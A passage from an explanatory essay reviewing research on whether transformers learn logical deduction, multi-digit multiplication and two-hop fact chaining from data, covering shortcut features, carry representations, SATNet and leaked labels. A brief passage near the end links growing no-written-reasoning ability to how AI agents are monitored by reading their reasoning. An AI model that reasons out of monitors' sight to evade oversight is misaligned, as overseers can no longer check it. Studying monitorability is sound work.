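Most logic problems are less carefully balanced than the cycle task. Abbe and colleagues also trained a transformer on random graphs with 24 nodes and 24 arrows. Half the pairs it was asked about were unconnected, and the rest were one to four arrows apart. Accuracy reached about 80% after only about 2,000 training steps. The model classified all the connected pairs correctly, but only about 60% of the unconnected ones.

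A simple rule does just as well, with about 82% accuracy. It predicts "not connected" if the starting node has no outgoing arrow or the destination has no incoming one, and "connected" otherwise. When the model predicted "not connected", one of those two conditions almost always applied. Abbe and colleagues then tested the model on graphs made of rings, where every node has an incoming and an outgoing arrow and the path is only two, three or four arrows long. The model predicted "connected" every time, so it scored 50%.

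### The same logic problems, sampled differently

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) found the same failure in a network that had seemed to master deduction. Each of their SimpleLogic problems consists of facts ("Alice is happy"), rules with one to three conditions ("if happy and cautious, then sad") and a query ("is Alice sad?"). A problem has 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules, and requires at most six steps of reasoning. The adjectives have no meaning beyond the rules.

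A standard way to solve such problems is forward chaining, which starts with the facts, adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are all known, and repeats until nothing new appears. Zhang and colleagues set the weights of BERT, an early transformer language model from Google, by hand so that it carries out this procedure. The first layer reads the problem, and each later layer performs one round of chaining. Their 12-layer version solved every problem that needed ten steps or fewer.

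To see whether training would find such a solution, they generated problems in two ways. The "rules first" method picks random facts and rules and works out what follows. The "labels first" method decides at random which adjectives are true, then picks facts and rules that agree with this. Either method can produce every problem in SimpleLogic, and forward chaining solves them all. Here is how often the trained BERT was right, by the number of reasoning steps:

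| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Training on both kinds of problem gave high accuracy on both. But when Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the labels-first method so that queries had more alternative proofs, accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2%. If the network had learned forward chaining, its accuracy would not have depended on how the problems were chosen.

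### Why counting the rules works

Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so with almost any way of generating problems, the query is more likely to be provable when a problem has more rules.

A tiny example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose there are three statements, A, B and C. A is a fact, C is the query, and each rule has one condition. Only six such rules exist: A→B, A→C, B→A, B→C, C→A and C→B. The query is provable if the problem includes A→C, or both A→B and B→C. Counting the possible sets of rules gives:

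| Number of rules | Possible sets | Sets that prove C | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |

If each number of rules from one to five is equally common, someone who answers "provable" whenever there are at least three rules will be right 79% of the time without reading any of them. Gradient descent can find this clue as easily as it finds a majority vote, because each additional rule by itself slightly shifts the odds that the answer is "provable".

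In the rules-first data, 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules were provable, compared with 92.7% of those with 80. To test whether BERT was using this correlation, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of the data in which half the problems were provable at every number of rules up to 80. On six-step problems, the accuracy of the BERT trained on the original data dropped from 95.5% to 88.3% on the balanced version. A BERT trained on the balanced version scored 68.1% on labels-first problems, compared with 57.3% for the one trained on the original data.

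So removing one clue helped, but there are many others. More facts also make a query easier to prove, and rules with more conditions make it harder. Combinations of these are better predictors than any of them alone, which makes them expensive to remove. If a share p of the problems with some feature are provable, and p is more than half, balancing them means throwing away provable ones until there are only as many as unprovable ones, which leaves a fraction 2(1 − p) of the total. To end up with as many problems as before, one has to generate 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many:

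| Feature of the problem | Share provable | Problems to generate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as many |
| 15 facts, rules of a certain average length | 97.5% | 20 times |
| The same, with exactly 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

This is what it takes to balance just one combination of values. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such features from randomly generated data is computationally infeasible. Problems such as the cycle task can be designed without simple clues, but then gradient descent has nothing to start from.

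### Deeper networks and written derivations

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, ran into this dilemma when they tried to fix the shortcuts. They used the same two ways of generating problems, trained on rules-first problems of up to six steps, and tested on labels-first ones. (Logicians call rules like those in SimpleLogic Horn clauses.)

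They changed the training in three ways. They paired many problems with others that had almost the same statistics but the opposite answer, which cut the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02. They let every part of the problem attend to every other part. They also trained the network both to answer directly and to write out a full derivation, while preventing the direct answer from using the written derivation.

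On problems of up to six steps, training on derivations raised the accuracy of direct answers by an average of 18.9 percentage points, and full attention raised it by 8.4. The near-twins added 7.1 points when combined with derivations, but without derivations their effect was −0.6 points, with an uncertainty of 7.8. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a network whose progress depends entirely on the clues has no usable learning signal once they are gone. Removing the shortcuts exposes the other failure, the difficulty of learning the chain.

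Even with all three changes, an 8-layer network correctly answered only 62% of six-step labels-first problems, compared with 95% of problems of the kind it had trained on. When Vompa and Tammet increased the number of layers from 8 to 128, direct answers became as reliable as written derivations on problems of up to six steps. Written derivations remained more reliable on longer problems, which they tested up to twelve steps.

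The number of layers matters because each layer can combine information from across the problem only once. With forward chaining, a proof of six steps takes about six layers. When every rule has one condition, a faster method merges A→B and B→C into A→C, then merges the merged rules, halving the chain's length each time. If rules have several conditions, the merged rules get longer and more numerous, and the method soon becomes impractical.

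Vompa and Tammet found signs of both methods in an 8-layer network. For rules with one condition, the answer could be read from the network's internal vectors after a number of layers close to the logarithm of the proof length. For rules with three conditions, this took about as many layers as the proof had steps. They can't fully explain why reliable answers on six-step problems required so many more layers than either method needs.

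This is a good result for what a network can compute in a single pass, but it is not a success for end-to-end training, because the network was trained on written derivations of the same problems, even though it had no access to them when answering directly. Vompa and Tammet also labelled each token with its role, such as the conclusion of a rule, which made the problem easier to parse.

### When written proofs hurt

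Writing out steps does not always help on longer problems. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) built PITA, a set of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic with proofs in the Lean language. They trained two versions of pretrained language models from three families, one to write a proof before deciding whether a statement is true and one to decide at once. The training statements had proofs up to the median length, and the test statements had longer proofs.

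On the two broadest sets of statements, which vary widely but have fairly short proofs, the models that wrote proofs usually did better, especially the larger ones. On two narrower sets, the models that answered directly did better. The biggest gap was about 50 percentage points, for a 7-billion-parameter model on statements based on the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two).

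Proofs of the pigeonhole principle can be exponentially long in this kind of logic, and the models that wrote proofs often didn't finish. When they did finish, they generally made fewer wrong judgements than the direct models. The direct models didn't need to find a proof, because counting pigeons and holes, for example, can settle many cases without the logical steps. The other narrow set only requires checking whether a given statement appears in a list of alternatives. Success on these sets is therefore weak evidence that the direct models had learned to carry out long deductions internally.

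### Can learning from data ever give exact logic?

*Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (Dong, Jamnik and Liò, 2026) argues that more data and longer training will never be enough for a system to reason at the symbolic level. The paper studies syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, like "all A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C". Of the 256 forms, 24 are valid. By the paper's standard, a system reasons at the symbolic level if it recognises every valid form and can give a counterexample to every invalid one, even on unfamiliar inputs.

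One of their arguments concerns training data. The premises above imply both that all A are C and that some A are C. A language model choosing the next word after "therefore" has to divide a total probability of one between "all" and "some", so it can't give both a probability close to one. It can do so if it instead classifies each conclusion separately as valid or invalid.

They also argue that end-to-end training involves contradictory goals, because a good image recogniser fills in missing parts of a picture, whereas a logical reasoner must not add anything to the premises. They show this conflict causing errors in Euler Net, a network whose input is premises drawn as overlapping circles. But a network can learn to fill in parts in some situations and not in others, so the conflict does not prove that end-to-end training cannot produce a logical reasoner.

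Their experiments are more convincing than these arguments. Euler Net scored 99.8% on its original test but only 56% on randomly drawn circles. Repeated retraining on its own mistakes raised this to 97%. They also asked GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, about all 256 forms in four styles of wording. It judged 98% to 100% of them correctly, but only 90% to 93% of its answers had both a correct judgement and a correct explanation. When the names were random strings, all 256 judgements were right but 25 of the explanations were wrong.

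The experiments by Dong and colleagues show that high accuracy doesn't prove that a system follows the rules of logic, which is also the lesson of SimpleLogic. But they also argue that explanations can never become as accurate as the answers because training stops once accuracy reaches 100%, and that isn't true of training on the usual losses. The loss keeps falling as the correct answer becomes more probable, even when every answer is already right. Developers can also train a model on its explanations.

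The best evidence against the general claim is a case where gradient descent did find an exact procedure. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained transformers to determine which nodes of a graph are connected. They first trained two-layer transformers on random 20-node graphs. These models were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate ten-node chains.

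To explain this, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer. The input is a table A with a 1 wherever two nodes are neighbours or identical. Multiplying A by itself shows which nodes are within two steps of each other, and A³ shows which are within three. One attention layer can multiply three copies of the current table, so the distance covered triples with each layer, from 3 steps to 9 to 27. A network with L layers can therefore handle all graphs whose longest shortest path is at most 3^L steps. Ye and colleagues prove that with non-negative weights it can't handle every graph beyond that limit.

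The chains of ten nodes are only nine steps long, so two layers should be enough. The problem was the training data. Under certain symmetry assumptions, the weights split into one part that multiplies the tables and another that gives high scores to pairs of nodes with many neighbours. If two connected nodes are more than nine steps apart, the first part can't connect them, and the only way to reduce the loss is to strengthen the second part. Graphs with separate pieces weaken the second part, because it predicts connections in them that don't exist.

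Ye and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions on the data, training drives the second part to zero and leaves only the exact procedure. When they removed graphs with paths longer than nine steps from the training data, the ordinary two-layer transformer also solved the chains. A small share of overly long paths did no harm in the simplified version. Training only on graphs well within the limit didn't work, because the network then failed on longer paths that it should have been able to handle.

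Learning from data can thus produce exact deduction, up to a length that depends on the number of layers. This is consistent with the results on the cycle task, because the training targets are different. Ye and colleagues' network must output the full table of which nodes are connected, so the target for a chain from a to d also includes the connections from a to b and from a to c. In the cycle task, the target is a single yes or no about two nodes at opposite ends of a path.

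Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers trained with a single yes-or-no target failed to learn whether one node can reach another, even in graphs with 8 nodes. Chain length can't be the whole reason, because the same transformers also failed to learn whether a graph contains a particular arrow, which takes no chaining. They learned that task once the training included a target for every arrow. GPT-5, which could write out its reasoning, solved the path problems in graphs of up to 128 nodes.

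## Multiplication and chained facts: what goes wrong inside transformers

Long multiplication is also a chain, since each carry depends on the one before it. The correct steps are well known, so researchers can inspect the inside of a trained network to check which ones it has learned.

Number the digits of the two factors from the right, so that a0 and b0 are the units. Column k of the calculation adds up every product of two digits whose positions sum to k:

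s_k = sum of all a_i·b_j with i + j = k.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, add the carry from the previous column and call the total ĉ_k:

ĉ_k = s_k + r_(k−1).

The last digit of ĉ_k is the digit c_k of the answer, and whatever stands in front of it is the next carry, r_k. Here is the whole calculation for 3,714 × 2,986:

| k | Column sum s_k | Carry in | ĉ_k | Digit c_k | Carry out |
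| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4·6 = 24 | 0 | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 4·8 + 1·6 = 38 | 2 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 4·9 + 1·8 + 7·6 = 86 | 4 | 90 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 | 4·2 + 1·9 + 7·8 + 3·6 = 91 | 9 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 1·2 + 7·9 + 3·8 = 89 | 10 | 99 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 7·2 + 3·9 = 41 | 9 | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 3·2 = 6 | 5 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is 11,090,004. If the first carry were 1 instead of 2, the next four digits would be 9, 9, 9 and 8 instead of 0, 0, 0 and 9.

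The digits at the two ends of the answer are much easier to predict than those in the middle. The units digit depends on only two of the eight input digits, and the leading digits of the factors usually give a good idea of the first digit. The middle digit c3 depends on all eight input digits.

Computing part of column 3 correctly helps very little, even in predicting only whether c3 is odd or even. A product of two random digits is even three times out of four, so a network that knows one of the four products can guess whether s3 is odd or even with about 56% accuracy. But the carry from column 2 is odd nearly as often as it is even, so a network that doesn't know the carry loses almost all of that advantage when predicting c3. The remaining signal is faint, whereas for the parity of random bits it is exactly zero.

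### A network that learns only the ends

Bai and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. The network wrote each answer directly, starting with the units. It got about 1% of the products completely right and about 81% of the digits. Its accuracy was the same after 13 passes through the data as after 60. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better, getting 1% of products and 80% of digits right.

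The network scores 1% on the training problems as well as on new ones, so overfitting is not the cause. It learned c0, c1 and c7 almost immediately and c2 somewhat later, but it never learned c3 to c6. Once it had learned the other digits, nearly all of the remaining gradient came from these four, but their loss stayed flat.

Bai and colleagues describe this as a local optimum. Their measurements are consistent with that, but also with a plateau where the loss could still be lowered and the gradient is too noisy to show how. A gradient measured on a small sample is rarely zero even at a true minimum, so we can't use its size to distinguish the two.

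A second network of the same small size reached 100% on new problems. Its training data at first included the written working, and Bai and colleagues removed eight tokens of it after each pass until only the question and answer remained. Two layers are therefore enough to do four-digit multiplication without writing anything down, but ordinary training didn't find the right weights.

### What the successful network does

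Bai and colleagues compared the two networks by changing one input digit at a time and measuring how much the scores for each output digit changed. In the successful network, the scores for the middle digits of the answer responded to all the input digits that should affect them. In the failed network, those scores did not respond properly to the lower digits of the factors.

They also used linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in one of the network's internal vectors, with weights that researchers fit so that the sum predicts some quantity. If a probe predicts ĉ_k accurately, the vector contains ĉ_k in a simple form. Probes recovered ĉ_2 to ĉ_6 far more accurately from the successful network than from the failed one.

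The attention patterns suggest how the successful network gets there. In the first layer, each head attends to just two digits, one from each factor, and the result stays at the position where the head did this. The second layer then collects the pairs it needs from those positions. For c2, the pairs come from these places, among others:

| Position in the text | Pairs stored there by the first layer |
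| --- | --- |
| b0 | a2 and b0 |
| b2 | a1 and b1, a0 and b2 |
| c0 | a1 and b0, a0 and b1 |

The first three pairs make up s_2, and the other two belong to column 1, which supplies the carry. These links form a tree with c2 at the top and the input digits at the bottom. Each digit of the answer has its own tree. An attention head can only average vectors, so the first layer stores a mixture of two digits, and later parts of the network have to turn it into a product.

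Just before the network outputs a digit, its internal vectors for the ten digits form two stacked pentagons, one for the even digits and one for the odd. A digit's corner gives its remainder when divided by 5, and its pentagon gives its remainder when divided by 2, which together determine the digit. This code suits a calculation in which only the last digit of a sum matters. The failed network has no visible pattern of this kind.

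Bai and colleagues then tested whether the running value ĉ_k was the missing ingredient. They attached a small linear readout to two attention heads in the second layer and added a term to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · average of (readout − ĉ_k)²,

where the average covers all eight digits of the answer and λ sets how much the extra term counts. With this change, the two-layer network learned multiplication with 99% accuracy. It again learned the ends first, then worked inwards, and learned c5 last.

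This is strong evidence that the obstacle was the hidden running value, not the size of the network. The method still supervises intermediate steps, because the network receives a correct intermediate result as a target for every digit. Bai and colleagues present it as a way to learn multiplication without supervision from written steps, which is accurate only in that no steps appear in the text. The method also requires somebody to know in advance that ĉ_k is the quantity that matters.

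### A space between the digits

A year later, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer transformer with 4.8 million parameters on the same kind of problem, using only the final answer as the target. The model got 1% of the products right when the digits stood next to each other, but 89% when a space separated them, as in "0 1 2 3 * 0 4 5 6". Two more runs from other random starting weights reached 80% and 78%.

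Satariyan and colleagues suggest that spaces between digits help because a transformer predicts each token from the vector at the position before it. Without spaces, the network has to use the vector at one digit both to represent that digit and to work out the next one. With spaces, it can work out the next digit at the position of the space, which has no content of its own. They call this explanation plausible but did not test it against others. The spaces also give the network more positions at which to compute, and may make it easier to line up the columns.

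The network seems to use the spaces for the carry. Satariyan and colleagues found that its vectors at the space before a digit lie roughly on a ring, at positions that depend on the carry into that digit's column. To check whether this affects the answer, they took problems where the carry into column 3 was 10 and replaced the vector at that space with one from a problem where the carry was 5. The two problems nearly always had the same column sum. In 46% of cases, swapping the vectors after the third of the six layers changed the digit to the one that a carry of 5 would give. Swapping them after the fifth layer did so in 84% of cases.

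That is better evidence than a probe, which can find information that the network never uses. But the column sums matched, so the vector might contain the total ĉ_3 instead of the carry alone. For columns 4 to 6, swapping this one vector had only a partial effect. In column 4, the carry first appeared at the space before the neighbouring digit and moved to its own place later.

A transformer trained only on answers doesn't always get stuck. A six-layer network can learn most of multiplication this way, so whether a model gets stuck depends on how people write the problem and probably on the data as well. Bai and colleagues wrote that scaling does not help, and in their own setup, going from 2 to 12 layers didn't. As further evidence, they cite a model with 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned by Yang and colleagues (2023), that levelled off at 95% accuracy, but that is hardly the same failure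 as 1%.

The two studies are not directly comparable. Satariyan and colleagues used a million training examples, about 12 times as many as Bai and colleagues, and wrote the highest digit first. They also chose the examples so that problems with many carries were as well represented as problems with few. This selection uses knowledge of the hidden steps, even though the steps never appear as targets. Their network without spaces had the same advantages and still failed, so the spaces account for the success within their setup. However, they tested only one run without spaces and one size of network.

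Even with spaces, the network makes errors, mostly in the two middle digits. Nearly all of them are off by exactly one, as they would be if the carry were slightly wrong. The network reached 100% accuracy after 13,000 training steps when it could write out its working, compared with 78% to 89% after 100,000 steps when it could not.

### The order in which digits are learned

The network trained with spaces learned the outermost digits first, then their neighbours, and the two middle digits last. Neither of these networks learned the digits from the units upwards. People multiply in that order because each carry depends on the columns to its right.

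*Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) examined the order in which transformers learn the digits of an answer in simpler arithmetic. Transformers trained to add four numbers of up to three digits learned the thousands digit first and the units last, the reverse of the usual method. They did so even when the answer was written units first, which should favour the usual method. Transformers trained to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit learned from both ends towards the middle.

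For addition, the order follows from how much information a single input digit gives about each digit of the sum. If one of four random numbers begins with a 9, the total is likely to be large, so a leading digit gives some information about the thousands digit of the sum. But the last digit of one number gives no information about the last digit of the sum, because the other three numbers make every outcome equally likely. The same is true of every other pairing of a single input digit with a lower output digit.

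A lower digit is easier to predict once the carry out of its column is known. Suppose a column contains just two digits, one of which is 1. Knowing the 1 alone doesn't help predict the last digit of their sum, but if the column produced a carry, the other digit must be 9 and the sum ends in 0. A network that has learned the higher digits has some information about the carries and can use it to learn the next digit down.

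Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The network then failed to learn any of the lower digits, and its error on each stayed close to the 90% of random guessing. To rule out the noise from random targets as the cause, they also kept the correct digit but left it out of the loss, and the three lower digits remained at chance. The thousands digit is thus an easy target that makes the next one learnable, like the first terms of the staircase functions.

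Zhao and colleagues found that larger networks, with about 20 million and 100 million parameters, learned addition in the same order, as did a billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned. Networks can still reach the right answers despite this unusual order, but skills learned side by side can interfere with each other. For example, a network sorting 6589 and 6682 would sometimes output numbers that mixed the digits of the two. Such errors occurred in 6.6% of cases when the second and last digits implied opposite orders, as they do here, and in 3.6% when they implied the same order.

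### Two facts that do not connect

In multiplication, the same rule gives the running value for every pair of numbers, but with chained facts, the model has to retrieve the intermediate result from memory. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model first has to retrieve John Lennon, whom the question doesn't mention, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question and Lennon the bridge entity.

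Real facts are a poor test because the model's training data may contain the answer to the combined question. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, therefore invented 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The two-hop question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

For 450 of the chains, the training data included both facts and the two-hop question, answered with and without the intermediate step. For the other 243, the data included only the two facts, and the two-hop questions served as the test. With thirty wordings of each question, there were 68,580 training examples. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on them.

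All four models recalled the separate facts and could usually answer the new two-hop questions if they wrote down the spouse's name first. Without writing it down, they did no better than chance. For the two models where Balesni and colleagues could measure the loss, the correct city was about as likely as a city taken from another question. The models had not made even partial progress, although they had seen 450 examples of the kind of answer expected.

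The order of the layers may explain some of the failure, but not all of it. A transformer runs its layers once, from first to last, so if it stores the first fact in a later layer than the second, it retrieves Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But about half of all chains should be stored in the right order by chance. Balesni and colleagues tested the explanation by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, and the model still couldn't answer the questions.

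They also tried the remedy that had worked for multiplication, an extra loss on the intermediate result. This loss pushed the vector in the tenth of Llama's 32 layers towards the bridge entity, at the point where the question had just described that entity. The extra loss fell to zero on the training questions, but on new questions the vector did not represent the right person and accuracy stayed at chance.

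The extra loss probably helped with multiplication but not with chained facts because ĉ_k follows a general rule, so thousands of examples all teach the same calculation, whereas learning that Russ's spouse is Hay doesn't help a network predict anyone else's spouse. The network can minimise the extra loss on these facts by memorising 450 names. Balesni and colleagues also point out that their loss rewarded the model for finding the bridge entity but not for using it in the second step.

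### When facts do combine

The same models did better in some other conditions. When both facts of a chain always appeared in the same training document, Llama answered some of the new two-hop questions correctly. This is weak evidence of chaining, because a document that contains both Russ and Showing can teach the model to associate the two directly. Llama also answered some questions correctly when the prompt contained the facts, together with those of ten other chains, but then it didn't have to retrieve anything from memory.

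The best evidence comes from chains with one invented fact and one real one. For example, Balesni and colleagues trained Llama on the fact that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Llama could already name Scala's creator, but its earlier training could not have included anything about the invented person. Over 17 sets of such facts, it recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out intermediate steps. Since it could hardly answer a question without recalling the real fact, it connected the two facts in perhaps a third of the cases where it could recall both.

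Balesni and colleagues suggest that the problem is how the model represents the bridge entity. Learning "Russ is married to Hay" trains the model to produce a vector in its last layers that makes "Hay" the next word. Learning "Hay was born in Showing" trains it to retrieve the city from the vector that represents "Hay" as an input word in its early layers. Nothing in the training makes these two vectors alike. If the model writes down "Hay", the name re-enters the network as an ordinary input word and the problem disappears.

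This would explain the failure with two invented facts. It also fits a finding by Biran and colleagues (2024), which Balesni and colleagues cite, that models often identify the bridge entity internally but the rest of the network doesn't use it. It doesn't explain why one real fact is enough for chaining to work. Scala may have appeared in so many roles during pretraining that the model can use it both as an answer and as a starting point, but this is a guess, and Balesni and colleagues leave the question open.

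Longer training on the right mixture of data can also help. Balesni and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2024) kept training small transformers on artificial facts long after the networks had fitted the training data. The networks eventually developed a two-step mechanism, a kind of late generalisation that researchers call grokking. The mechanism depended on the ratio of two-hop questions to single facts, and it did not work on facts outside the training distribution. In the experiment with the invented couples, each bridge entity appeared in two facts and at most one two-hop question, which may have been too few for training to favour a general mechanism over memorising.

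### How far current models get without writing

Large language models have become much better at answering questions that require chaining facts. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests them on real facts that are unlikely to occur together. For example, to name the state flower of the Nth US state, where N is Pushkin's age at death, a model needs to know that Pushkin died at 37, that Nebraska was the 37th state, and that its flower is the goldenrod. The models had to answer immediately, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

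| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. The figures for Gemini are less certain than the others because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt had to use a workaround, counting any response with visible reasoning as wrong.

For the Opus 4 and Gemini results, the prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, before the model answered. This is similar to putting spaces between digits. The numbers have nothing to do with the question, but they raised Gemini's score from 46% to 60% on two hops and from 18% to 34% on three. The benefit must come from having more positions at which to compute in parallel, because the numbers don't let the model pass any information through its layers a second time.

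Much of the difficulty seems to come from recalling the facts. Greenblatt also gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table of all possible answers for each step, so that it only had to look them up. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables several times, the model answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. This agrees with what Balesni and colleagues found when they put the facts in the prompt.

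Newer models can do considerably more mathematics without written steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks this ability. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that people often monitor AI agents partly by having another model read their reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing out steps, solve problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

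Some of this progress comes from better pretraining. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models built on a better text predictor are also better at reasoning without written steps. Certain architecture changes also improved this kind of reasoning.

A problem that takes a student forty minutes is difficult, but we can't infer from the time how many hidden steps it requires. The student may spend most of it on false starts, or on calculations that a transformer can do in parallel. Large language models have also been trained on a vast number of worked solutions that show the intermediate steps, so their ability to do arithmetic without writing out the steps is not evidence that gradient descent can discover those steps from answers alone.

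## Differentiable solvers, program machines and logic gates

An exact logic gate outputs only 0 or 1, so a slight change to a weight either leaves the output unchanged or flips it. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, which gives gradient descent no direction in which to adjust the weight. One way around this is to build a smooth version of the gate, called a relaxation, into the network. If a and b are the probabilities that two independent statements are true, "a and b" becomes a·b, and "exactly one of a and b" (XOR) becomes a + b − 2ab. Both formulas match the exact gates when a and b are 0 or 1, and between those values they generally have nonzero slopes that gradient descent can use.

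Gradient descent can fail even when every operation has a slope. The slope of the soft XOR with respect to a is 1 − 2b, which is zero when b = 0.5. In a chain of XORs these factors multiply, so almost no gradient gets through while the network's estimates of the bits are still near 0.5. The same shrinking product appeared in the task with the sloping lines. This is a failure of the gradient, because a good setting of the smooth system exists but the slopes don't lead to it.

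A relaxation can also let training reach a perfect score on a problem that has no solution. One version of fuzzy logic scores "a or b" as a + b, capped at 1, and "not a" as 1 − a. The four statements "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b" can't all be true, yet with a = b = 0.5 each of them scores 1. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) note in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that the best score under fuzzy logic need not correspond to any true-or-false solution, and that two logically equivalent formulas can have different relaxations. Adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of true and false values that satisfy the rules avoids both problems, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially.

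### SATNet, a solver that learns its own rules

A satisfiability problem (SAT) consists of true-or-false variables and clauses such as "a or not b or c". The task is to find values that satisfy every clause or, in MAXSAT, as many clauses as possible. Sudoku can be written this way, with 729 variables such as "this cell contains a 7". *SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) turned a MAXSAT solver into a layer of a neural network.

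Their relaxation replaces each variable by a vector of length 1. A fixed vector t stands for "true", and a variable whose vector is at an angle θ to t has a probability of 1 − θ/π of being true. Each clause then has a penalty, which, apart from a scaling factor, is

‖−t + s1·v1 + s2·v2 + …‖²,

where v1, v2 and so on are the vectors of the variables, and s is +1 for a plain variable, −1 for a negated one and 0 for one that isn't in the clause. The layer keeps the vectors of the known variables fixed. It goes through the unknown ones in turn, pointing each in the direction that reduces the total penalty most, until nothing changes. If the vectors have enough dimensions, this procedure reaches the lowest possible penalty.

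For the clause "a or b", with every vector equal to t or −t, the penalty is 9 if both variables are false and 1 otherwise, as logic requires. With three variables, the penalty is 16 if all are false, 4 if one or three are true, and 0 if two are true. So the penalty is lower for two true variables than for one, although the clause is satisfied either way.

SATNet has to learn the rules from solved examples because it isn't given the clauses. The numbers s are the layer's weights and can take any value. Wang and colleagues derived a formula for how the solution changes when the weights or inputs change, which lets gradients pass through the solver without storing every step of its search.

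The first test of SATNet was to learn the parity of 20-bit and 40-bit strings. The model chained copies of one layer, each taking the next bit and the previous copy's result. With only the final parity as a target, its error on new examples fell to zero within 20 passes through 9,000 training examples, while an LSTM's error never fell below 47.6%. This is consistent with the limits on learning parity, because the target included every bit and the chain was already structured to compute a running parity. Training therefore only had to find one two-input operation.

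SATNet also learned Sudoku from 9,000 solved puzzles and then solved 98.3% of 1,000 new ones. The best convolutional network that Wang and colleagues compared it with solved 15.1%. They then put an image network in front of SATNet and trained the two together on puzzles made of handwritten digits. This system solved 63.2% of new puzzles. Even with a perfect solver, it would have solved only about 75%, because an image network that reads 99.2% of digits correctly will often misread at least one of the roughly 36 given digits.

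### Leaked labels in visual Sudoku

*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2020) found that the training code behind the handwritten-digit result had accidentally given the image network the digits' labels. The result had appeared to show end-to-end training discovering a hidden step because the network was supposed to learn to identify the digits without labels.

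The loss compared all 81 cells of the output with the solved puzzle, including the cells given at the start, which SATNet passes through unchanged. When the input is symbols, the given cells are always right and add nothing to the loss. But when the input is pictures, the given cells contain the image network's estimates, so the loss provided step supervision by comparing every estimate with the correct digit.

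Chang and colleagues removed the given cells from the loss. Accuracy on visual Sudoku fell to 0%, even on the training puzzles, and the image network never learned to read digits better than chance. The change made no difference on puzzles presented as symbols.

They also found that 8 out of 10 runs failed even with the leaked labels. Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, reproduced these failures and traced them to the code, which had a small error in its gradient calculation and sent the loss on the given cells to the image network by an unhelpful route. After both problems were fixed, SATNet reliably solved about 66.5% of puzzles with the leaked labels, but still solved none without them.

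The version with leaked labels shows that good weights exist, so the failure lies in the gradient rather than the relaxation. An easier test by Chang and colleagues supports this. The input is a picture of one digit, and SATNet only has to learn which of ten output variables goes with which digit. When the image network and SATNet both had a learning rate of 0.001, 9 of 10 runs failed and accuracy averaged 19.9%. Lowering both rates to 0.0001 prevented complete failures, but accuracy was only 74.6%. When SATNet's rate stayed at 0.001 and the image network's rate was a hundred times lower, no run failed and accuracy was 96.3%. More tuning raised it to 99.1%, but none of the configurations solved visual Sudoku.

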